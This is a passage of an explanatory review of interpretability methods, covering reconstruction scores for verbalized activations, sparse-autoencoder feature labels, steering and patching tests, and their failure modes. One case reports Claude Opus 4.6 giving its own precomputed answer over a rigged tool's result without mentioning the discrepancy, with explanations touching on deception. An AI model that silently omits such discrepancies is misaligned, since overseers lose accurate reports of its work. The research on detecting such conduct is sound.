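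Denamganaï describes an experiment by Anurin that comes closer to swapping the reconstructor in a real NLA. Anurin gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. They still worked, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of the information must therefore be in a form that a reconstructor from outside the pair can use. The loss could come from private codes or from differences between the two target models.

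Training directly against ungrounded claims didn't help either. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for writing clauses that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but the share of grounded claims stayed the same. In another test, on the small open model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words with whichever false ones kept the score highest. These replacements avoided about 87 per cent of the penalty for a randomly chosen falsehood, so the score offers little protection against false claims chosen to keep it high.

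### How Anthropic's researchers use the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never present the score as proof that an explanation is true. They state that nothing in the training objective requires the text to have any meaningful relation to the activation. They advise reading explanations for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs at several nearby tokens. They then try to confirm their findings by another method.

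Their own measurements support the advice. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details, and claims that had also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be true. But again, these were all claims about the text. A verbalizer might misinterpret ten neighbouring activations in the same way because they are similar, in which case repetition would be much weaker evidence for a claim about the model's reasoning.

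In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did. Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

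Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the researchers work this way, but object that independent confirmation is hardest to get for the things NLAs are meant to uncover, such as a hidden objective, because nobody has planted the answer in an ordinary model. This seriously limits what researchers can establish with an NLA, but they can still reasonably use it to suggest hypotheses.

Dingeto instead trains the target model so that chosen facts remain easy for a probe to read, then checks explanations against the probe. On Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 96.5 per cent of the time. This is a far better check than the reconstruction score, but it works only for facts chosen in advance and shows only that the activation contains them. When Dingeto patched the activation, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may make little use of the facts the probe reads.

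### Dictionary reconstructions don't validate labels either

Randomly shuffling all the labels in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would not change the autoencoder's reconstruction score. Under Dingeto's test, no dictionary label would be grounded.

The score may not even show that the features represent something the model has learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models (2026)* compares autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with autoencoders trained on an untrained copy of the same model. Both sets of autoencoders explained about the same fraction of the variance. The untrained copy has random weights, so the features that rebuilt its activations can't have stood for concepts it had learned.

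Reconstruction constrains NLA text more than it constrains dictionary labels, because the text has to carry enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. But people who work with dictionaries usually test a label by checking whether it predicts where the feature is active, or by changing the feature and running the model. They don't usually offer the reconstruction score as evidence for the label.

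## Does steering a feature confirm its label?

A feature's label is usually based on the texts that activate it, and researchers often steer the feature afterwards to check the label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, quote Anthropic researchers who turned features up and down to see if outputs changed "in intuitive ways". Ronge and colleagues point out that this check relies heavily on steering, because the model that writes the label is given no information about how the feature affects the output.

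Ronge and colleagues tried the approach on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with openly available dictionaries. They reproduced basic labelling and steering, but the effects of steering depended on the layer, strength and context, and they found it hard to tell features with similar themes apart. Their title refers to a coffee feature that becomes active on coffins. If steering such a feature made a model write about coffee, the result would agree with the label, but the feature would still be an unreliable detector of coffee.

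### One feature, two vectors

A sparse autoencoder learns two vectors for each feature. The encoder uses one of them, $w_f$, to set the feature's strength:

$$z_f = \sigma(w_f \cdot h + b_f)$$

Here $b_f$ is a fixed offset and $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. The other vector is the decoder direction $d_f$, which a researcher adds when steering. The two vectors must work together well enough to rebuild the activation, but they can differ.

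Suppose $w_f = (1, 0)$ and $d_f = (0.6, 0.8)$. The feature's strength depends only on the first number in the activation, so its label will describe texts where that number is large. Steering changes the second number more than the first. If later layers mostly use the second number, the label may be a poor guide to what steering does.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures one form of this gap in the toy network whose true features are known. For 22 true features that each have a closely matching decoder direction, it checks whether the matching dictionary feature ever becomes active when the true feature is present. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 never did, and in a degraded one, 17 never did. In a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small, 1 of 7 never did, but seven features are too few to estimate a rate. Such a feature can still steer the model, as the earlier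 example of two opposite features showed, so successful steering doesn't even show that the feature responds to the concept.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared what activates a feature with what the feature makes a model write. They started with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to an intermediate vector to see which tokens the vector favours. Applying it to a feature's decoder direction gives a list $L_f$ of the 20 tokens the direction promotes most.

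The input score is the proportion of a feature's most activating tokens that are on this list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_f\}|}{|T|}$$

$T$ consists of the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. If 40 of 50 such tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.8.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature strongly. They find the token from $L_f$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

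$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 250,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 multiplies the probability by 0.996, so the output score is roughly how much steering raises the probability of the best token on the list.

Neither score uses a written label. A low input score means that the feature activates on different tokens from the ones its direction promotes, which is a reason to doubt that a label based on the activating tokens will predict the promoted ones.

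Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 from the 2B version and 4,200 from the 9B. Most features with a high input or output score scored near zero on the other measure. Depth explains much of this. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. These middle features may still matter a great deal, because the logit lens skips the later layers through which they would normally act.

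One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering it had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model write "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its direction promoted "hair", and steering it produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

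Arad and colleagues count the first case as a failure to steer, but the feature's label could still be right. They note that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". If the feature represents the current word being "primary", we should expect a word like "school" next. The mistake would then be to assume that a feature for a word makes the model write that word.

Some features that scored high on both measures behaved in a similar way. One promoted "contact" most strongly but made the model write "lenses". More generally, features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to make the model write words that often occur next to the word each feature promoted most strongly.

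Choosing features by output score clearly improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from a feature's list, $L_f$, appeared in 20 tokens of steered text. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score above 0.9, while keeping random sets of the same size made no real difference. This result is partly circular because the selection and the evaluation both use $L_f$.

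A less circular test used AxBench, a steering benchmark on which dictionary features had done badly. A language model rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the user's instruction, for a combined score between 0 and 2. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Putting the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the original benchmark.

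The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is relative to the lower scores that AxBench reported for dictionaries. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered runs, the gains are about 1.9 and 1.2 times. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature appears to drop its concept rather than find a better feature for it.

### Descriptions drawn from a feature's effects

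If labels based on activating texts miss a feature's effects, we could write labels from the effects instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to do this. The first applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and has a language model describe the tokens the direction most promotes and suppresses. The second clamps the feature at a high value on 32 random snippets of text and has the language model describe the tokens whose scores changed most.

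They compared these output-centric descriptions with ordinary ones for about 12,000 dictionary features and neurons in Gemma-2 2B, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each description had to pass two tests:

- For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
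- For the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two randomly chosen ones. A judging model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature did better on the input test, and those based on the feature's effects usually did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 per cent. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider the output test fairly noisy. Features that don't correspond to words, such as those that track position in a text, are also hard to describe from a list of tokens.

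They also read the two kinds of description side by side for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41 per cent of cases, and the output-centric description was a more general version of the other in 23 per cent. In another 23 per cent, they covered different aspects that made sense together. The researchers saw no clear relation in the remaining 13 per cent.

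One example is a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Someone might label it "business competition" from the activating texts alone or "war" from the effects alone, but the two together suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The 13 per cent is harder to interpret because a description with no connection to a feature still has a one-in-three chance of passing the output test. Some of the unrelated pairs may therefore contain a wrong description.

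A feature's effects on the model's output are often related to what activates it, so those effects can also help find activating inputs. Some dictionary features never become active on any text in the dataset used to label them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for such features from descriptions of their effects on the output and lists of the tokens they promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the inactive features in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one token from the list.

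### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

The evidence so far concerns single features, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability with the usual check on whether labels predict where features are active. They scored steering with the same kind of rating that AxBench uses, averaged over 100 features per dictionary.

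The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we pick two dictionaries at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest dictionaries and −0.22 among those with about 520 features active on each token, but each group had only 15 dictionaries.

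Wang and colleagues then ignored the labels and selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model, and also worked better than selecting by output score.

They conclude that interpretability and usefulness are no longer linked among the features that steer best. Their evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The correlation of −0.07 is between a dictionary's interpretability and its percentage improvement from feature selection, not between its interpretability and how well the selected features steer. A dictionary that starts with a low steering score can easily improve by a large percentage.

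The correlations are also weak evidence about individual labels, because a dictionary's average could be the same whether the relationship between its features was strong or absent. Paulo and colleagues did look at individual features in their work on automatic labelling. Arad and colleagues report that, in that work, labels with better activation-based scores were on average slightly worse at describing causal effects.

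Tan and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limitation, because its published averages over 20 concepts don't show how often a feature that separated texts well failed to steer. But they do show that the problem isn't confined to AI agents. A text about the concept activated the experts' chosen feature more than another text did about 99.5 per cent of the time. Yet steering with these features raised the judge's relevance rating only about 2.3 points above the better control on a four-point scale.

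Some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, so people had already chosen them partly for their effects. This may partly explain why the experts' features worked better for steering than the agents' features.

### What activation statistics leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that better statistics on activations can't, in general, close the gap, because ordinary texts only show how a model responds to the activations those texts produce.

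A small example gives the idea of the proof. Suppose that in all the texts a researcher has collected, the second number in the activation $h = (h_1, h_2)$ is 1. Here are three rules the model might follow to turn the activation into a score for some answer:

$$F(h) = h_1, \qquad G(h) = h_1 + 5(h_2 - 1), \qquad K(h) = h_1 - 5(h_2 - 1)$$

The rules $F$, $G$ and $K$ give the same scores on every collected text. But adding the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the score by 0.6 under $F$ and by 4.6 under $G$, and lowers it by 3.4 under $K$. Any statistic that compares activations with outputs on these texts will be the same for all three rules, so the researcher can't use it to predict even whether steering will make the answer more or less likely.

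The proof applies whenever steering pushes the activation in a direction along which the activations from the collected texts don't vary. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, partly because they analysed groups of at most eleven prompts. A larger sample would cover more directions.

A researcher with access to the model can do better by computing its gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in the activation. Multiplying this by the planned edit gives a prediction of the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues compared such predictions with those of a simple probe on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. (The probe looks worse than a coin toss, probably because it only reads the last token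 and predicts no change at all for features that are inactive there.)

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 features as relevant to the task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A feature can therefore be associated with a correct answer and still make that answer less likely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

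### When the effect depends on the context

The output score and most steering tests assume that a feature has roughly the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues tested this assumption by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If the effect is consistent, these changes should all point in about the same direction.

They studied three dictionaries for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features, and distinguished value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as which country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which are tied to an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by part of the same string, and the model has to give the word that came next the first time.

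Few features of either kind had a single consistent effect. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a small number of directions, usually more than one, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

The scatter makes sense for a copying feature, which helps the model repeat the next word. It will make "enlarged" more likely in one prompt and some other word in another, though it could be doing the same job each time. A researcher who adds its direction to a neutral prompt and looks for a particular topic in the output will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the feature is meaningless.

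Hoang and colleagues selected the two kinds of feature by different methods and found thousands of value-like features but at most 78 pointer-like ones for any task. The difference between the groups may therefore partly reflect the selection methods.

### A wrong label, or more than one meaning?

We could read these mismatches as a success for interventions, because the experiments showed that effects implied by the labels didn't happen. Tan and colleagues' results fit this reading fairly well. Experts found features that steered much better in the same dictionaries, so the agents' choices were often probably poor. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined descriptions fit it too. If adding information about effects produces a description that does better on both tests, the original label was incomplete.

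On the other interpretation, a feature has no single meaning that a label could capture. The business and war feature is a good example, because steering it doesn't refute the claim that business texts activate it. The same goes for most of the features that Arad and colleagues measured, which scored high on either their input or their output and near zero on the other. The toy features that never respond to a concept but can steer the model towards it are an even clearer example.

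The evidence seems to favour a modest version of the second reading. A label such as "war" describes both what activates the feature and what the feature does, and it can be right about one and wrong about the other. Steering tests only what the feature does, so whether it succeeds or fails, the label may still be right or wrong about which texts activate the feature.

A single description could still work. "Helps to write about business conflicts as wars" covers both the inputs and the outputs of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature, and "repeats the word that followed last time" would cover a copying feature. These descriptions are longer than ordinary labels and mention the context, so they also yield more specific predictions. Hoang and colleagues' value-like features are harder to describe because their effects vary even when the information they are tied to stays the same, and it isn't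 clear what description would predict the variation.

Even when steering a feature produces the topic its label names, other features may contribute to the effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features with many similar decoder directions nearby generally needed less steering to change how often a model refused requests. Their explanation is that adding one direction also pushes the activation along similar ones. If this is right, the effect may come from a group of related features, and some of the apparent support for one feature's label may come from the effects of its neighbours.

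### Why a failed test doesn't show that the concept is missing

Khan and colleagues' results also show how easily a steering test can miss an effect. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points at any strength they tried. Yet pushing hard in the opposite direction made refusals drop substantially, so these features weren't unresponsive. The program that counted refusals also caught only 57.5 per cent of them, which would have hidden some of the increases. (The next section deals with how the choice of strength affects such tests.)

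A concept may also be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest activation-based scores is not the best way to steer. It found that features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and it suggests selecting these split features too. If a researcher tests only one of these features and sees little effect, the others may still carry the concept.

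Some features may detect a concept without the model using them to write about it. A feature in layer 16 of Gemma-2 became active on the word "exposure" and had an input score of 0.8, but its output score was 0, and the steered example that Arad and colleagues print is about children's breakfasts. The activations did carry the information that the word was there, but the prediction that adding this direction would make the model write about exposure was wrong.

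## When does an intervention mislead about what a feature does?

Gemma's "exposure" feature failed its steering test although it did detect the word. A steering test can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the model produces what the label predicts but through a process it never uses on ordinary text. This error is harder to catch, since people rarely look for mistakes in a result they expected.

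### Activations that no text produces

Suppose the activations for some kind of text have only two numbers each and all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. If a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies well outside the circle. No text of this kind produces that pair, even though each number is normal by itself.

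Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swaps like this will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes. They also measured three common interventions on language models, including replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. In all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. Steering can move activations even further. Grant and colleagues cite experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15, and the Golden Gate feature was set to ten times its maximum.

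An unnatural activation does no harm if whatever is unnatural about it doesn't affect the later layers. For example, if a weight matrix $W$ gives $Wv = 0$ for the added vector $v$, then adding $v$ to the activation $h$ doesn't change the matrix's output, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. The edit does harm when it activates a part of the network that ordinary text leaves inactive, or changes some behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues add that the harm depends on the claim. How the edit works matters when studying what the feature normally does, but not when the only goal is to make Claude talk about a bridge.

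The simplest control is to repeat the test at several strengths, including ones the feature reaches on real text, and to report how much each edit changes the activation's length and direction.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an unnatural activation can imitate a successful test. They studied patching along a direction, which copies one component of an activation $h_A$ into another activation $h_B$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the edit is

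$$h'_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Imagine an activation $(x_1, x_2)$ whose first number is 1 when the text mentions some concept and −1 when it doesn't. Nothing later in the model uses $x_1$. The second number is 0 on every text, but the output is $y = x_2$.

Now take $(1, 0)$ from a text with the concept and patch it into $(-1, 0)$ from a text without it. Copying $x_1$ alone gives $(1, 0)$, and $y$ stays at 0. Copying $x_2$ alone replaces a zero with a zero. But suppose the researcher patches along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the edit adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$:

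$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 because $x_1$ is linked to the concept and $x_2$ affects the output. Nothing connected the two before the patch, so the result misleadingly makes it look as if $v$ represents the concept and the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $x_1$ causally disconnected and one like $x_2$ dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary", which it does by tracking each name's position. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended, in this case to "John". They ran the search in layer 8, both inside the MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream after it.

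The table shows the percentage of GPT-2's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

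The second and third rows are the controls. In the residual stream, they barely change the result. In the MLP, removing the part that can't affect later layers eliminates most of the effect, and copying the full MLP activation moves the model slightly in the wrong direction.

An MLP gives the search many dimensions in which to find such directions. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 internal values but outputs a vector of only 768, so at least three quarters of the internal dimensions have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, which removed everything the layer had learned, they still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger.

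The problem extends beyond names. In the larger GPT-2 XL, a direction found by search made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect disappeared under both controls.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as discoveries about how a network represents things. They also argue that the control can reject a correct direction.

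Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. An input $x$ becomes the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so the third number plainly carries the signal. The part of its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that has no effect on the output is $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and removing it leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along the whole direction, but only 1.8 along the remaining part. The one direction that should pass the control therefore seems to fail it.

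This number depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to keep the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But then a false direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, passes too. This network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the part it ignores turns both candidates into that direction. So the toy network can't show that the control works, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and false directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the axes swaps their roles.

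The case for an illusion therefore rests on the real models. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small flipped the answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, which they see as a failure to find anything, while their own searches on another task succeeded around 85 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer.

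The whole-activation control seems the stronger of the two, because the objection about geometry doesn't apply to it. The MLP could still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch could separate them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

### Does this affect dictionary features?

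DAS found its direction by searching for an effect on the model's output. A sparse autoencoder is trained without using that output, so nothing in its training pushes a decoder direction to combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. Many dictionaries are also trained on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions there because no earlier component can bypass the stream, and they found no part of it that is disconnected from every later component.

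That makes the exact illusion less likely, but a large strength can cause a similar problem. Suppose the autoencoder in the two-number example has learned the direction $(1, 0.05)$, which is almost right. The feature adds only 0.05 to the output at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 20 it adds 1, as much as the false patch did. Selecting features by their effect, as Arad and colleagues do with their output score, also brings back some of the search, but in a much weaker form because it can only choose from the dictionary's fixed list. Vectors made by editing an NLA explanation can produce the same artefacts.

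Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for a way to detect these false successes. In a normal model nobody knows which successes are false, so they planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit measures the activation along some direction and stays silent until the value passes a threshold:

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

They set $b$ slightly above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reached on any of their test prompts, so the model answers those prompts as before, but an intervention can push $u \cdot x$ above $b$. Switching the planted units off then shows whether an intervention's success depended on them.

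Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did not help detect false successes, although a large distance is the obvious warning sign. In a task of choosing between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", distance from the nearest natural activation had an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46 for picking out the false successes among successful interventions. If anything, the false successes lay closer to natural activations than the real successes did.

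Liu and Chen got much better results by looking at later layers. Let $D$ be the difference between the scores of the two possible answers after the edit. They rerun the model, but clamp every later MLP neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and call the new difference $D_{\text{clamp}}$. Their measure is the share of a typical margin that this removes:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}|D_{\text{natural}}|}$$

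If an edit produces a difference of 4, clamping neurons to their usual range reduces it to 1, and a typical natural difference is 3, then the measure is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. This means that neurons working outside their usual range accounted for 3 of the edit's 4, as much as a typical natural difference.

This control had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, like the point (1, 1) outside the circle, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations closer to natural ones recovered some of the loss, but not on every model and task.

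Search made false successes far more common. When models had planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the search could still make verbs agree with a different subject after Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that carry the real signal. About 30 per cent of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons.

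None of these experiments used dictionary features. The results suggest that an ordinary direction at moderate strength rarely produces a false success in this way, but the control can miss pathways whose neurons all stay within range.

### When another part of the model takes over

An ablation can fail to change the output even when the model was using the feature. Suppose a feature has strength $z = 1$ and a later layer fills in whatever is missing:

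$$y = z + \max(0,\; 1 - z)$$

Normally the second term is 0 and the feature supplies the whole output. Ablating the feature raises the second term to 1, so $y$ doesn't change. McGrath and colleagues, whom Makelov and colleagues cite, found such backup behaviour in large language models, where components that normally do nothing became active when the researchers removed another component. GPT-2 Small also has attention heads called backup name movers, which act somewhat like the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

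Holding the later components at their values from the unedited run exposes this kind of backup. In the example, the second term then stays at 0 and $y$ falls to 0. Ameisen and colleagues' constrained patching has a similar effect within the layers it fixes. Ablating the feature with later components held fixed shows what it was contributing, while letting them respond shows whether the model can compensate for its loss.

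Freezing doesn't help if two features in the same layer already carry the same information. If $y = \max(z_1, z_2)$ and both features have strength 1, ablating either one leaves $y$ unchanged, and a researcher can only see that $y$ depends on them by ablating both. The same can happen when a dictionary splits one concept over several features. Researchers can check for this by ablating the features together, but that is a bigger edit, so they have to show that its size alone didn't cause the effect.

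### One feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared single features, sets of three and random directions, each at several strengths. A typical steering check uses one feature at one strength. They did most of the work on Qwen3-1.7B, with follow-ups on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small models. Most comparisons use the same six prompts: three introspective ones, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and three requests for practical instructions on tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres.

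One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most tended to begin by saying, for example, that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered this feature while asking Qwen questions about itself, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. For comparison, the residual stream vectors on their six usual prompts averaged about 1,577 in length.

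| Strength added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers the usual detector flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Adding more of the feature made disclaimers rarer, which shouldn't have happened if the feature simply produced them. At +500, many answers instead sounded like a contemplative philosopher. When asked whether it was sentient, Qwen wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection".

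Much of this text was poor, and only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The result on Gemma is clearer, because steering damaged the text less. Steering a similar disclaimer feature at −200 made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6 per cent, and reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent. The vocabulary was nearly as varied as in unsteered text, and 88.9 per cent of the answers passed the stricter check.

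Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes what the feature does in one range of strengths, not the direction as a whole. Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation for Qwen. They gave the texts that activate the feature to two new labelling models without showing them the original label. Both models described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers. If that is the better label, the original was too narrow, and a contemplative voice at +500 is roughly what we should expect. All the labels came from answers to introspective questions, though, and a broader collection of texts might have led to a different one.

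The expected behaviour can fall at high strength because the text breaks down, even if the feature has no second effect. Steering with another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", produced more philosophical vocabulary as strength rose to +500, but almost none at +1,000, where 88.9 per cent of outputs were broken. A sweep over strengths therefore has to check text quality at each strength.

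Nobody yet knows how common real switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further example, but Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

### Removing three features together

Another test combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The three features' directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Steering any one of them at −500 left the practical instructions intact, but steering all three at −500 produced text laid out like a recipe with little sensible content, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" followed by invented codes where the details should be. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the features as individually replaceable but jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content.

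The combined edit is nearly twice as long as each single one, so its size might explain the damage. To test this, the researchers compared it with other edits that change the activation about as much. Random directions at a strength of 1,000 multiply the activation's length by 1.58, while the three features multiply it by 1.50. Both leave the activation with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. The researchers then used a strict detector to count completions with placeholder text.

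| Edit | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken by the usual detector | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone at −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

The difference between 7 of 72 and 6 of 2,400 is too large to be chance. If anything, it understates the gap, because the researchers found that three of the six flagged random completions contained ordinary abbreviations or explanations in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the soup prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the three features and 2 of 400 for the random directions. But seven completions from three prompts are weak evidence for a claim about how Qwen fills texts with content.

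Random directions also did damage. They reduced the variety of words by a third and set off the usual detector more often than the three features did, but the damage was of a different kind. The other sets of features are a better control than random directions, because they too are real dictionary directions active in practical instructions. They often did more damage by the usual measure but never produced placeholders. So the placeholder effect seems specific to the original three features, at least among the six sets that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried.

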